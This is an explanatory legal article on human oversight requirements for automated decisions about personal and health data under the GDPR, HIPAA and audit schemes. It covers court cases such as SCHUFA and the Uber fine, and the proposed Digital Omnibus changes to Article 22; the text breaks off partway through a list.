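# Human oversight requirements for automated processing of personal and health data

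## Which rules and audits cover software that handles personal and health records?

Human oversight requirements are rules that require a person to check, or be able to correct, what software does with records about people. They matter wherever banks, insurers, hospitals and public offices let programs sort applications, flag claims or update files. These rules are spread across several laws. In Europe, they are mainly in data protection law, especially the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects medical records, while separate rules govern insurers' refusals to pay for treatment. Companies also buy voluntary audits to show customers that they handle data carefully. The best known lead to a SOC 2 report, which an accountant writes, or a certificate that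 the company meets a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

A company that hosts patient files for clinics in Boston and Berlin may have to obey both HIPAA and the GDPR, and its customers may also demand a SOC 2 report.

### Data protection law

The GDPR governs almost any handling of personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable living person. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law register, defines "processing" to include consulting, altering, disclosing and erasing data, so software that only opens a file of personal data is covered. The regulation does not cover private household use or police work. A company with no office in the EU must still comply if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there.

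The GDPR places duties on both controllers and processors. The European Data Protection Board's page *Data controller or data processor* defines the controller as the party that decides "the how and why" of the processing. The processor handles data on the controller's behalf and only on its instructions. A hospital that uses a software company's program to sort referrals is a controller, and the company that runs the program for it is a processor. They must sign a contract that lets the hospital audit the company. The hospital is responsible for its own compliance and may also face a fine for the company's failures. The company owes patients compensation only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or went outside the hospital's lawful instructions. If the company used the referrals for its own purposes, it would be deciding the "why" and would meet the definition of a controller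 for that use.

Health data belong to the special categories, along with genetic data and data revealing ethnic origin or religious belief. Organisations may not process special category data unless one of ten listed exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers diagnosis, treatment and the running of health services, provided that someone under a duty of professional secrecy does the processing or takes responsibility for it. That duty requires the person to keep the data confidential but not to check the software's conclusions.

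Each member state has an independent supervisory authority that receives complaints and can impose fines. Breaches of organisational duties, such as security and record-keeping, carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles to €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles, the special category rules or individuals' rights, which include those under Article 22 on decisions that software makes alone. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore be fined up to €40 million for breaching Article 22. People can also sue for compensation, including for non-financial harm.

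The regulation may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced that the member states had agreed their position on amending it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that they still had to negotiate with the other EU institutions, so the present text remains in force. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. California has written its own rules on automated decision-making, and Kyoungsic Min expects the state to begin enforcing them on 1 January 2027 (*The ADM moment*, November 2026).

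### US health privacy law

HIPAA is narrower, because it depends on who holds the data. Under eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations, a covered entity is one of the following:

- a health plan, such as an insurer or Medicare
- a clearinghouse, which converts billing data from one format to another
- a health care provider that sends health information electronically in a standard transaction, such as an insurance claim

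A business associate is an outside person or firm that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information (PHI) for a covered entity, for example to process claims or analyse data. Its subcontractors count as business associates too. PHI is identifiable information about someone's health, care or payment for care, in any medium. The definition excludes, among other things, records a hospital keeps about its staff as their employer.

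When the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the rules, it accepted that many other organisations use identifiable health information but explained that its jurisdiction covers only the listed bodies. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces the comment. A blood-pressure reading in a hospital file is PHI, but the same reading generally lies outside HIPAA if it is in an app that the patient bought privately from a firm working for no covered entity. Under the GDPR, the reading would be special category data in both places.

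Two parts of HHS share enforcement. According to CMS's *HIPAA Enforcement Statistics*, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the privacy and security rules, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the rest, such as the rules on formats for electronic transactions. eCFR's *Imposition of Civil Money Penalties* sets out four tiers of penalties, which rise with fault. Under the current amounts in HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026), an organisation that did not know of a violation, and could not reasonably have known, faces $145 to $73,011 for each one. For wilful neglect that it fails to correct within 30 days, the range is $73,011 to $2,190,294. The higher figure is also the yearly cap for identical violations in every tier. Each day that a violation continues counts as a separate violation, so an organisation can reach the cap more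 easily than the lower figures suggest.

Few complaints end in a payment. In its 2024 compliance report to Congress, HHS counted 30,256 new complaints and 28,228 resolved ones. Nine of the complaint investigations ended in settlements or penalties totalling $1,180,781, an average of about $131,000. HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) also opened 730 reviews on its own initiative. More often, as HHS's *Enforcement Data* explains, OCR gives technical assistance or has the organisation change its policies, training or safeguards. When it settles, it accepts a percentage of the possible penalty and imposes a corrective action plan with monitoring. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade journal, reported four such settlements in April 2026, totalling a little over $1.1 million, each with two years of monitoring. For an organisation of any size, making the required changes under monitoring may well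 cost more than the payment.

### Guidance, attestations and certificates

The GDPR and HIPAA are binding law. Regulators also publish guidance that explains how they interpret the law and what they expect to find in an inspection. An organisation can depart from guidance without breaking the law, but it must then show in another way that it complied with the law. Much of what Europeans know about human review comes from such guidance, and a court may interpret the law differently.

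An attestation is an accountant's professional opinion on statements a company makes about itself. SOC 2 is the usual form for companies that store or process data for others. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, maintains the scheme, and its *System and Organization Controls* describes a family of services in which accountants report on a service company's controls. A control is a procedure or technical measure that the company says it operates and that an auditor can test, such as a monthly check of who has access to patient files. In 2011, when the format was new, the Journal of Accountancy presented it as a way for organisations that outsource work to oversee their suppliers. Auditors judge the controls against the Trust Services Criteria, which, according to the accounting firm EY, cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

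The company chooses which subjects its report covers, and this limits what a customer can learn from it. The report of ANS (2025), a British IT services company, covers only security. ANS designed its controls to give "reasonable assurance that its service commitments and system requirements were achieved", which is typical wording for such reports. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, and the company itself made the commitments. To find out whether anybody checks the accuracy of automated outputs, a customer would need a report that also covered processing integrity, and would have to read which controls the auditor tested.

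A certificate is a simpler document, issued after an independent certification body inspects an organisation's management system (its policies, responsibilities and routines for improvement) and confirms that it meets a published standard. ISO writes the standards but does not certify organisations itself. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI systems.

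Statutes generally do not require a company to obtain a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate. Customers require them by contract and do most of the enforcing. An auditor who finds failures can qualify the opinion, and a certification body can withdraw a certificate, but neither can impose a fine. The company risks losing business, and perhaps a lawsuit for breach of contract. The GDPR provides for its own certification schemes, and an authority that sets a fine must consider whether the organisation followed an approved one. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate does not count as a GDPR certification merely because it covers some of the same subjects.

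### Three places for a person

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan and the bank's software marks her application for rejection. A person at the bank could become involved at any of three points.

Under **prior review**, a loan officer reviews an applicant's file before the lender sends a decision. The officer sees the software's conclusion alongside the applicant's payslips and may approve the loan even if the software recommended refusal. Under **review on request**, the system sends refusals automatically, and an officer reconsiders a case only if the applicant objects. Under **system supervision**, no one has to read individual files. Staff monitor refusal rates, test samples and study the logs, and may discover after a month that the software misreads the income of self-employed applicants.

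Prior review can stop a mistake before it does harm, but it takes an officer's time on every application. Review on request takes far less time but helps only applicants who know they may object and do so. Supervision can reveal a pattern that no officer would notice in a single file, though this applicant may still not get her loan unless the bank reopens the old cases. A bank can combine all three.

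The choice between supervising the system and having a person hear each applicant depends partly on the purpose of human involvement. Min argues that the case for oversight rules like those in the EU's AI Act weakens as AI becomes more accurate than people, while privacy law's rules on automated decisions remain persuasive because they rest on self-determination. If Min is right, low error rates cannot fully replace a person who listens to the applicant. If the only purpose is accuracy, supervision might be enough, and might even be better.

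The loan example also shows why an employee's presence alone is not enough. Here, a solely automated decision means a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when the reviewer has the competence, information, time and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. If an officer clicks "confirm" on three hundred refusals an hour, those decisions are still solely automated.

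### Software agents

Most of these rules were developed for programs that score or recommend, such as one that returns a credit score or a recommendation to refuse an applicant. A person or another program still has to act on the output. However, in the SCHUFA case, which lawyers at Covington summarise in Privacy Laws & Business (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

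A software agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses steps and uses tools to carry them out, for example by writing to a record. An agent told to handle a loan application might look up the applicant's account, request a missing payslip, correct an address, enter a refusal and send the letter, deciding the order as it goes. It does not stop for an officer to accept or reject its output unless the bank builds in a pause.

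Under the GDPR, every one of those steps is processing, including the first look at the account. This supports Min's further argument that privacy law suits agents better than AI statutes do, because it applies each time a system processes personal data, while AI statutes control entry to the market. The argument holds for general duties such as accuracy and security, but it is weaker for human review, because Article 22 concerns decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The refusal plainly qualifies, but the address correction probably does not, even if the agent got it wrong and the letter never arrives.

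A software agent cannot be held responsible under these rules, because controllers, processors, covered entities and business associates are all people or organisations. The duties stay with whichever of them deployed the agent. HIPAA's penalty rules make a covered entity liable for the acts of its "agent", but they use the word in its older legal sense, for a person or firm that acts on another's behalf.

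The table sets the main regimes side by side. Its last column gives the usual position, and several regimes have exceptions.

| Regime | What it regulates | Where it puts the human |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Decisions, within wider rules on all use of personal data | Prior review, unless an exception permits a solely automated decision; then usually review on request |
| UK data protection law | Decisions, within similar wider rules | Mostly review on request; stricter limits for special category data |
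| California's rules on automated decisions | Significant decisions | Review on request, or a right to opt out |
| HIPAA | Access to PHI, its use and its disclosure | Mainly system supervision |
| US rules on coverage decisions | Insurers' refusals to pay for care | Often prior review by a clinician, where the refusal rests on medical grounds |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the company says it operates | System supervision; review of single decisions only if the company lists it as a control |
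| ISO certificates | Management systems and their controls | System supervision |

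## When does European law forbid a decision made by software alone?

Article 22 of the GDPR forbids organisations from letting software alone make decisions about a person that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are three exceptions, and when one applies, the person can usually ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards. A stricter rule applies to health data, and most of the grounds on which hospitals and insurers ordinarily use medical records do not satisfy it.

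Article 22 prohibits the decisions it covers, so an organisation breaks the law by making one, even if nobody complains. Lawyers long disagreed about this because the text gives people a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, which could mean that an organisation may automate them until someone objects. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they finalised in February 2018, and the Court of Justice did the same in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023.

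### The elements of the prohibition

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the binding articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Software that only retrieves or sorts files has usually not made a decision yet. But if a recruiter opens only the top twenty applications on a ranked list, the ranking has eliminated everyone further down, and a regulator could well treat it as the decision.

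The word "solely" refers to the individual case. People at a bank choose the software, the data and the score below which the bank refuses a loan, but if none of them considers a particular applicant, the decision about her is still solely automated. Regulators and courts have developed tests for how much a loan officer must do with her file before the decision no longer counts as solely automated.

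A decision has legal effects when it changes someone's rights or legal status. Examples in the 2018 guidelines include cancelling a contract, refusing housing benefit and denying citizenship. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. The factors in the guidelines are whether the decision seriously affects a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether the impact lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. The guidelines give the examples of decisions affecting access to credit, health services, jobs and university places. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, but it might where an advertiser keeps showing high-interest loans to someone it knows to be in financial difficulty.

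### Contract, law and consent

An organisation may make a solely automated decision with significant effects in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Most of the argument about the contract exception concerns the word "necessary". Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation has another effective method that intrudes less on the person. The Court of Justice interpreted a neighbouring provision similarly strictly in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that data use is necessary for a contract only if it is objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose. A bank must assess whether an applicant can repay, but loan officers did that long before software could. The guidelines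 do allow that volume can make automation necessary, for example when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for one post and may need software to remove the unsuitable ones before anybody reads the rest. They do not specify how many applications are enough, or whether speed can count in the same way, as when a lender approves small purchases at an online checkout in two seconds.

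Under one exception, legislators can pass a law that allows decisions made by software alone. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. The law must authorise the automated decision itself and protect the people it affects, so a general statutory power to lend money or pay benefits would not be enough.

Consent is a limited basis for automated decisions because it must be freely given. If a bank tells applicants to accept an automated decision or go elsewhere, few of them have a real choice. Their consent is much more likely to be valid if the bank also offers a human decision on the same terms, perhaps with a longer wait. People may also withdraw their consent at any time, so the bank must keep offering human decisions.

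Paragraph 3 sets the minimum safeguards for decisions under the contract and consent exceptions. The person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards, and recital 71 lists human intervention among those it should include.

This review happens only on request and can be slow. The GDPR gives an organisation one month to act on the request, or up to three if it is complex, and Article 22 does not oblige the organisation to suspend the decision in the meantime. The delay may be tolerable for someone who has lost a phone contract, but a tenant who needed a loan for a deposit will probably have lost the flat by then.

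### Health data

Paragraph 4 adds conditions for solely automated decisions based on special category data. Besides meeting one of the three exceptions, the organisation needs either the person's explicit consent to the use of those data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It must also have suitable safeguards in place.

A health insurer might ask applicants about their medical history and let software accept or refuse them. Even if the insurer can show that the decision is necessary for the contract, it needs explicit consent or a suitable law to use the answers, because paragraph 4 does not list contracts as a ground. The GDPR's medical-care ground normally lets a hospital use a patient's record for diagnosis and treatment without needing consent under data protection law. But that ground is not enough if the hospital's software rejects a referral to a cardiologist and nobody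 looks at the referral.

| Ground for using health data | May staff use the data to decide? | May software decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | Yes | Yes, if an Article 22 exception also applies |
| A law serving a substantial public interest | Yes | Yes, if an Article 22 exception also applies |
| Diagnosis, treatment and running health services | Yes | No |
| Protecting the life of someone who cannot consent | Yes | No |
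| Public health, such as controlling an epidemic | Yes | No |

Explicit consent is a poor legal basis for automated decisions in a public hospital. A patient who can get a scan only by agreeing to an automated decision has hardly agreed freely, and under recital 43 an organisation should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if it is a public authority. The hospital's realistic options are to have a clinician decide before the decision takes effect or to rely on a statute that authorises the automated decision.

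Under section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, an insurer's software may decide a claim alone if it grants what the customer asked for. The software may also apply binding fee schedules for medical treatment, but if the customer then receives less than the full claim, the insurer must offer human intervention on request. The law expressly permits the use of health data in both cases. This division seems sensible, since customers rarely need protection from a decision to pay their claim in full.

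Organisations may also be handling health data without realising it. In October 2024, in a case about the German pharmacy Lindenapotheke, the Court of Justice held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription. The case did not concern lending, but by the same reasoning paragraph 4 could apply to a lender whose software uses an applicant's spending at pharmacies and clinics to predict default. The lender would then need explicit consent to the use of those data or a suitable law.

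### When a score is already the decision

Many organisations buy a score from another organisation and make the formal decision themselves. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the Court of Justice had to decide which step counts as the automated decision when two organisations divide the work this way.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had reached the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against the agency, and OQ took the authority to the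 administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court of Justice held that the score can itself be the decision, because "decision" has a broad meaning that includes the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness. SCHUFA produced that result entirely by software. To assess the effect on the applicant, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank will refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

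The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. The agency would then owe the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender would owe one but could not give it, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

Under the ruling, a score is an automated decision only if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it when it enters into, carries out or ends a contract with the person. The Court did not say in what percentage of cases the score must determine the outcome, but "almost all cases" is plainly enough. A lender that treats the score as one item among several, and often lends to people with poor scores, probably does not draw strongly on it. Between these two cases, whether the agency's score counts as an automated decision depends on how its customers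 use it, which the agency may not know unless it asks them or limits that use by contract.

An agency that falls under Article 22 needs an exception of its own. The Wiesbaden court thought that only the German law on credit scoring could provide one, and it doubted that law's compatibility with the GDPR. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells hospitals a risk score, if staff almost always follow the score when deciding who gets a place on a treatment programme.

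### What the person can ask to know

The right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it. The GDPR requires organisations that make these decisions to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when they collect the data and whenever someone asks for access to their data. The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025.

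A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, based on an automated credit check, had judged the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked for an explanation, and an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not given enough information. The authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to do so, and the dispute returned to court in Vienna.

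The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not meet this requirement, because most people could not use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. A lender could tell an applicant that the software would have approved the loan with one missed payment on file instead of three. She could then check whether the record was correct, and would have a specific point to raise with the person who reviews her case.

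An agency cannot refuse access simply because the information is a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in access against the interest in secrecy and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access that would reveal a business secret, but the Court held that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance.

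The judgment leaves companies a fair amount of protection, since they need not publish their models. It is more demanding for those whose software is hard to interpret, because an organisation that cannot establish which of an applicant's data affected the decision will struggle to explain it to the Court's standard, and the judgment makes no allowance for technical difficulty.

### The Uber fine

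In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for leaving decisions about drivers' accounts to software. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France about incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's 8 October summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, took the complaints to the French authority. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

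It found that Uber had breached Articles 22 and 13. The Article 22 breach concerned drivers' accounts. When Uber suspected fraud or a driver's customer reviews were too low, its system automatically deactivated the account for a time, and when the low reviews persisted, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers could not earn through Uber while their accounts were closed. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions.

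The facts closely fit the elements of Article 22. Passengers' ratings influenced the outcome, but no passenger decided to close an account. Temporary deactivations counted as well as permanent ones, so an organisation cannot assume that a decision escapes Article 22 because it is reversible. A driver who loses a week's income during a fraud inquiry has suffered a significant effect even if the inquiry clears him. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled against Uber in 2023 over the automated deactivation of several drivers.

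Uber's revenue was about $44 billion in 2024 and has grown since, so the fine is roughly 2% of a year's revenue, half the 4% maximum. It is also far larger than two earlier Dutch fines that followed complaints from the same group of French drivers. The first, €10 million in January 2024, was mainly for unclear information about how long Uber kept drivers' data. The second, €290 million that August, was for sending the data to the United States without adequate protection.

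The EDPB notes that Uber has stopped the practices. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment, so the fine could be reduced and the findings could change. Even if both stand, the drivers receive nothing from the fine and must claim compensation separately.

For platform workers, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further than Article 22. A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

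### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would change Article 22 for everyone else. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (19 November 2025) started the process, and two of its changes to the article caused most of the dispute.

The first concerns the opening words. The Commission wanted to replace the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only where one of the three exceptions applies. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, objected that this abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi (2026)). AK Europa (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also described the present law as a general ban and accused the Commission of moving away from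 it to make automated decisions easier.

The two versions are logically the same, because "you may do this only if" forbids exactly what "you may not do this unless" forbids. The objection is stronger as a prediction about judges, who tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously. The Commission's wording would also have removed the word "right" from a provision in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, which could matter when someone sues.

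The change to the contract exception matters more. Under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. For example, a bank has to decide whether to lend, so its automated decision would count as necessary even though a loan officer could have made it. Read literally, this opens the contract exception to almost any decision about whether to lend, insure or hire. Applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, but in practice many decisions that a person now reviews in advance would be reviewed only if the applicant asked.

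The Commission justifies the change on grounds of legal certainty, and the argument has some merit. If automation is unnecessary whenever a human could do the work, the contract exception will almost never apply, because humans can do almost all of this work at some speed and cost. The guidelines already accept that automation can be necessary in such cases, in their example of an employer with tens of thousands of applicants, but they don't tell businesses where the line is. Industry support for the package has been more general. *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (FEDMA, 2026), a joint statement by European technology associations dated 24 June 2026, argues that companies should spend less time on compliance and more on building and scaling, and that clear, risk-based rules are compatible with a high level of privacy. These arguments are a better reason to specify when volume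 or speed justifies automation than to stop asking whether a human could decide.

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. Their best-known objection was to a narrower definition of personal data, which, as White reports, the member states also opposed. The opinion also influenced other parts of the Council's work. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, records that the Presidency, the member state chairing the talks, considered the opinion when preparing a second compromise text. However, the note attributes the main change to Article 22 to requests from several national delegations, which wanted to keep both the prohibition with limited exemptions and the provision's character as a right.

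Civil society groups had noticed this shift in the Council's first draft. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the article's structure. But the Council kept the other half of the Commission's idea. According to the April note, recital 38 would ease the contract test so that a decision could be necessary for a contract even if software was not the only possible way of making it.

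The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the draft of 22 June, has the fullest wording. Its Article 22 again opens with the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The safeguards remain, including human intervention on request. Under Recital 38, a controller may automate a decision that a human could also take. If several automated solutions are equally effective, the controller should choose the least intrusive. The controller compares only automated solutions, so a loan officer would not count as the less intrusive alternative.

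The member states thus kept the form of a prohibition but accepted much of the Commission's change. How much they accepted depends partly on the legal weight of a recital. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary that favours stronger reform, complained that the Council had moved many of the Commission's changes into recitals and EDPB guidance, which influence interpretation but are not binding. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from the article it explains. If only the recital eases the contract test, a court could still interpret "necessary" in the same way as in the 2018 guidelines, and businesses would not have the certainty the Commission promised them.

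None of this would loosen the rule on health data. The June draft adds two grounds for using special category data, one for sensitive data that remain incidentally in AI systems and one for checking identity with biometrics. Solely automated decisions based on special category data would still require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. A health insurer might find it easier to show that its automated refusals were necessary for a contract, but it would still need applicants' explicit consent to use their medical answers.

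The package could also affect how people discover automated decisions. The Commission proposed that an organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and a company might argue that this is not a data protection purpose. Turki (2026) reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The June draft of the Council of the EU is narrower because the organisation would have to demonstrate abusive intent. That would help someone like the customer in the Dun & Bradstreet case, whose claim to an explanation rested on the right of access.

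Member states did not adopt the June draft on schedule. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Czech industry association AAVIT, reports that a group led by Germany asked for more time. Ambassadors agreed a mandate (document 14756/26) only on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) mentions one late addition to the GDPR part, a Commission report on whether the obligations of small companies are proportionate. Neither White nor Rudl reports a late change to Article 22. The June wording is therefore a good guide to the Council's position, although its negotiators will defend the October text.

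Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June, and MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) noted that it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments. According to Rijo, the privacy group noyb judged that 248 of those from the centre-right EPP, Parliament's largest group, would weaken privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the political camps still disagreed widely in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which it can begin negotiating with the Council and the Commission. In the meantime, a lender that lets software refuse applicants and relies on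 the contract exception must still be able to show why a loan officer could not have made the decision.

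## What must a reviewer do for European law to count the review?

A review counts if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the software's decision and considers the relevant data before deciding. This test comes from the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, because the GDPR, unlike the newer British and Californian rules, does not define meaningful involvement. Courts and regulators have since had to work out what proof satisfies the test. If a review fails it, the decision is solely automated and Article 22 can apply.

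### The 2018 guidelines

According to the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the core of the test is that human involvement must be more than symbolic, and that the person involved must be authorised and competent to change the decision. A junior bank clerk who understands a credit file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score would not meet the test alone. Nor would a manager who has that power but does not know that the software misreads the income of self-employed people.

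The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. According to a related passage quoted in lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University blog, a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. A loan officer who sees only a score has no other factors to consider, so she can only agree with it or guess. The guidelines do not specify how much of a file is relevant. The loan officer presumably needs the payslips and the reason for a missed payment, but does not have to redo the software's arithmetic.

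The guidelines warn organisations against fabricating human involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles to people without any real influence on the result. They also tell controllers to record, in the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, how far people are involved and at what stage. Review on request must meet much the same standard, but the reviewer must also consider anything the affected person adds.

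### Uber's fraud reviewers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that British drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. One concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed each driver's case.

According to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the law firm BDK Advokati, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Two employees on Uber's risk team then made the final decision, following protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's information. The software looked, for example, for drivers who repeatedly cancelled rides within a short time (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). The district court had accepted Uber's defence in 2021. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court relied on Uber's explanation that both employees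 had to agree, and it found that this was meaningful human intervention.

The Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. According to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, the court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber said in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions to deactivate people it had identified as fraudulent. Its messages to the three drivers did not describe what they had done wrong. The risk team worked in Kraków, and the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and based its decision on that conversation (WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*).

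The remaining driver lost. Uber had told this driver what behaviour led to the closure and had held a personal interview beforehand. Nobody disputed that the interview took place, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened.

As written, Uber's procedure met most of the 2018 test. Its reviewers could stop a deactivation and had instructions to consider other facts, but Uber could not show that they had considered them in these three cases. The unanimity rule did not show this either, since two reviewers who both defer to the software will always agree. The team's location should matter less, because someone in Kraków can read a file and telephone a driver in London.

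BDK Advokati concludes that people must have a real opportunity to give their views before an automated decision, but Article 22 does not require that opportunity before the decision. A better reading of the ruling is that it treats contact with the driver as evidence of human involvement. A loan officer who reads the payslips and records why she accepted or rejected the score could probably prove her involvement without calling the applicant.

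The finding also determined which drivers could demand an explanation. The court held that the GDPR's right to information about the logic of a decision applies only when the decision is solely automated, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed could not rely on it. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading because software can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes. He points out that Austria's data protection authority granted a similar request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. The Amsterdam reading has the strange result that people whose cases are properly reviewed have less right to learn how the software assessed them.

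Uber was slow to comply with the judgments. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that a court ordered the company to pay €584,000 in penalties in a follow-up ruling in October 2023. A newer collective claim, published on the Dutch courts' website Rechtspraak, concerns decisions that no person reviews. The foundation WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 by using software to set drivers' pay for each ride and choose who is offered the work. Nobody could check each of those decisions in the seconds available, so Uber would have to show that they fall outside Article 22 or within an exception.

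### The Spanish criteria

Spain's data protection authority has published more detailed criteria, which concern the conditions in which the reviewer works. The law firm Hogan Lovells summarises them under four headings:

- **Competence**, in the sense of formal power: may the person change the outcome?
- **Preparation and training:** can the person evaluate the decision and the factors behind it, knowing what the system can and cannot do?
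- **Independence and diligence:** does pressure from the organisation or from outside, or automation bias, influence whether the person questions the decision?
- **Means:** does the process give the person the information, resources and time to intervene before it is too late?

The independence criterion adds the most to the 2018 test. For example, a bank might authorise its loan officers to overrule the software but publish a monthly ranking of who clears the most files. Officers who stop to question a score fall in the ranking, so most will learn to question fewer scores. They still have formal authority to overrule the software, but a regulator applying the Spanish criteria would have good reason to doubt their reviews.

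The Dutch authority's draft guidance for consultation, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human intervention. It takes the same approach to police decisions, which come under a separate EU directive.

### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *TechDispatch #2/2025* (September 2025) examines why human oversight often fails and identifies twelve mistaken assumptions. It offers no legal interpretation, but it is useful to any organisation that has to prove a review was real.

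Two of these assumptions concern the software: designers expect it to operate only in the conditions they planned for, and to pass unusual cases to a person. Software passes on unusual cases only if someone has built in a way for it to recognise them and stop. In the EDPS's example, a benefits system should alert a member of staff when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. Without that alert, the applicant's case may never reach the reviewer who is supposed to protect her.

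Seven assumptions concern how people and software work together. Organisations wrongly assume that:

- a recommendation does not influence the reviewer's judgement
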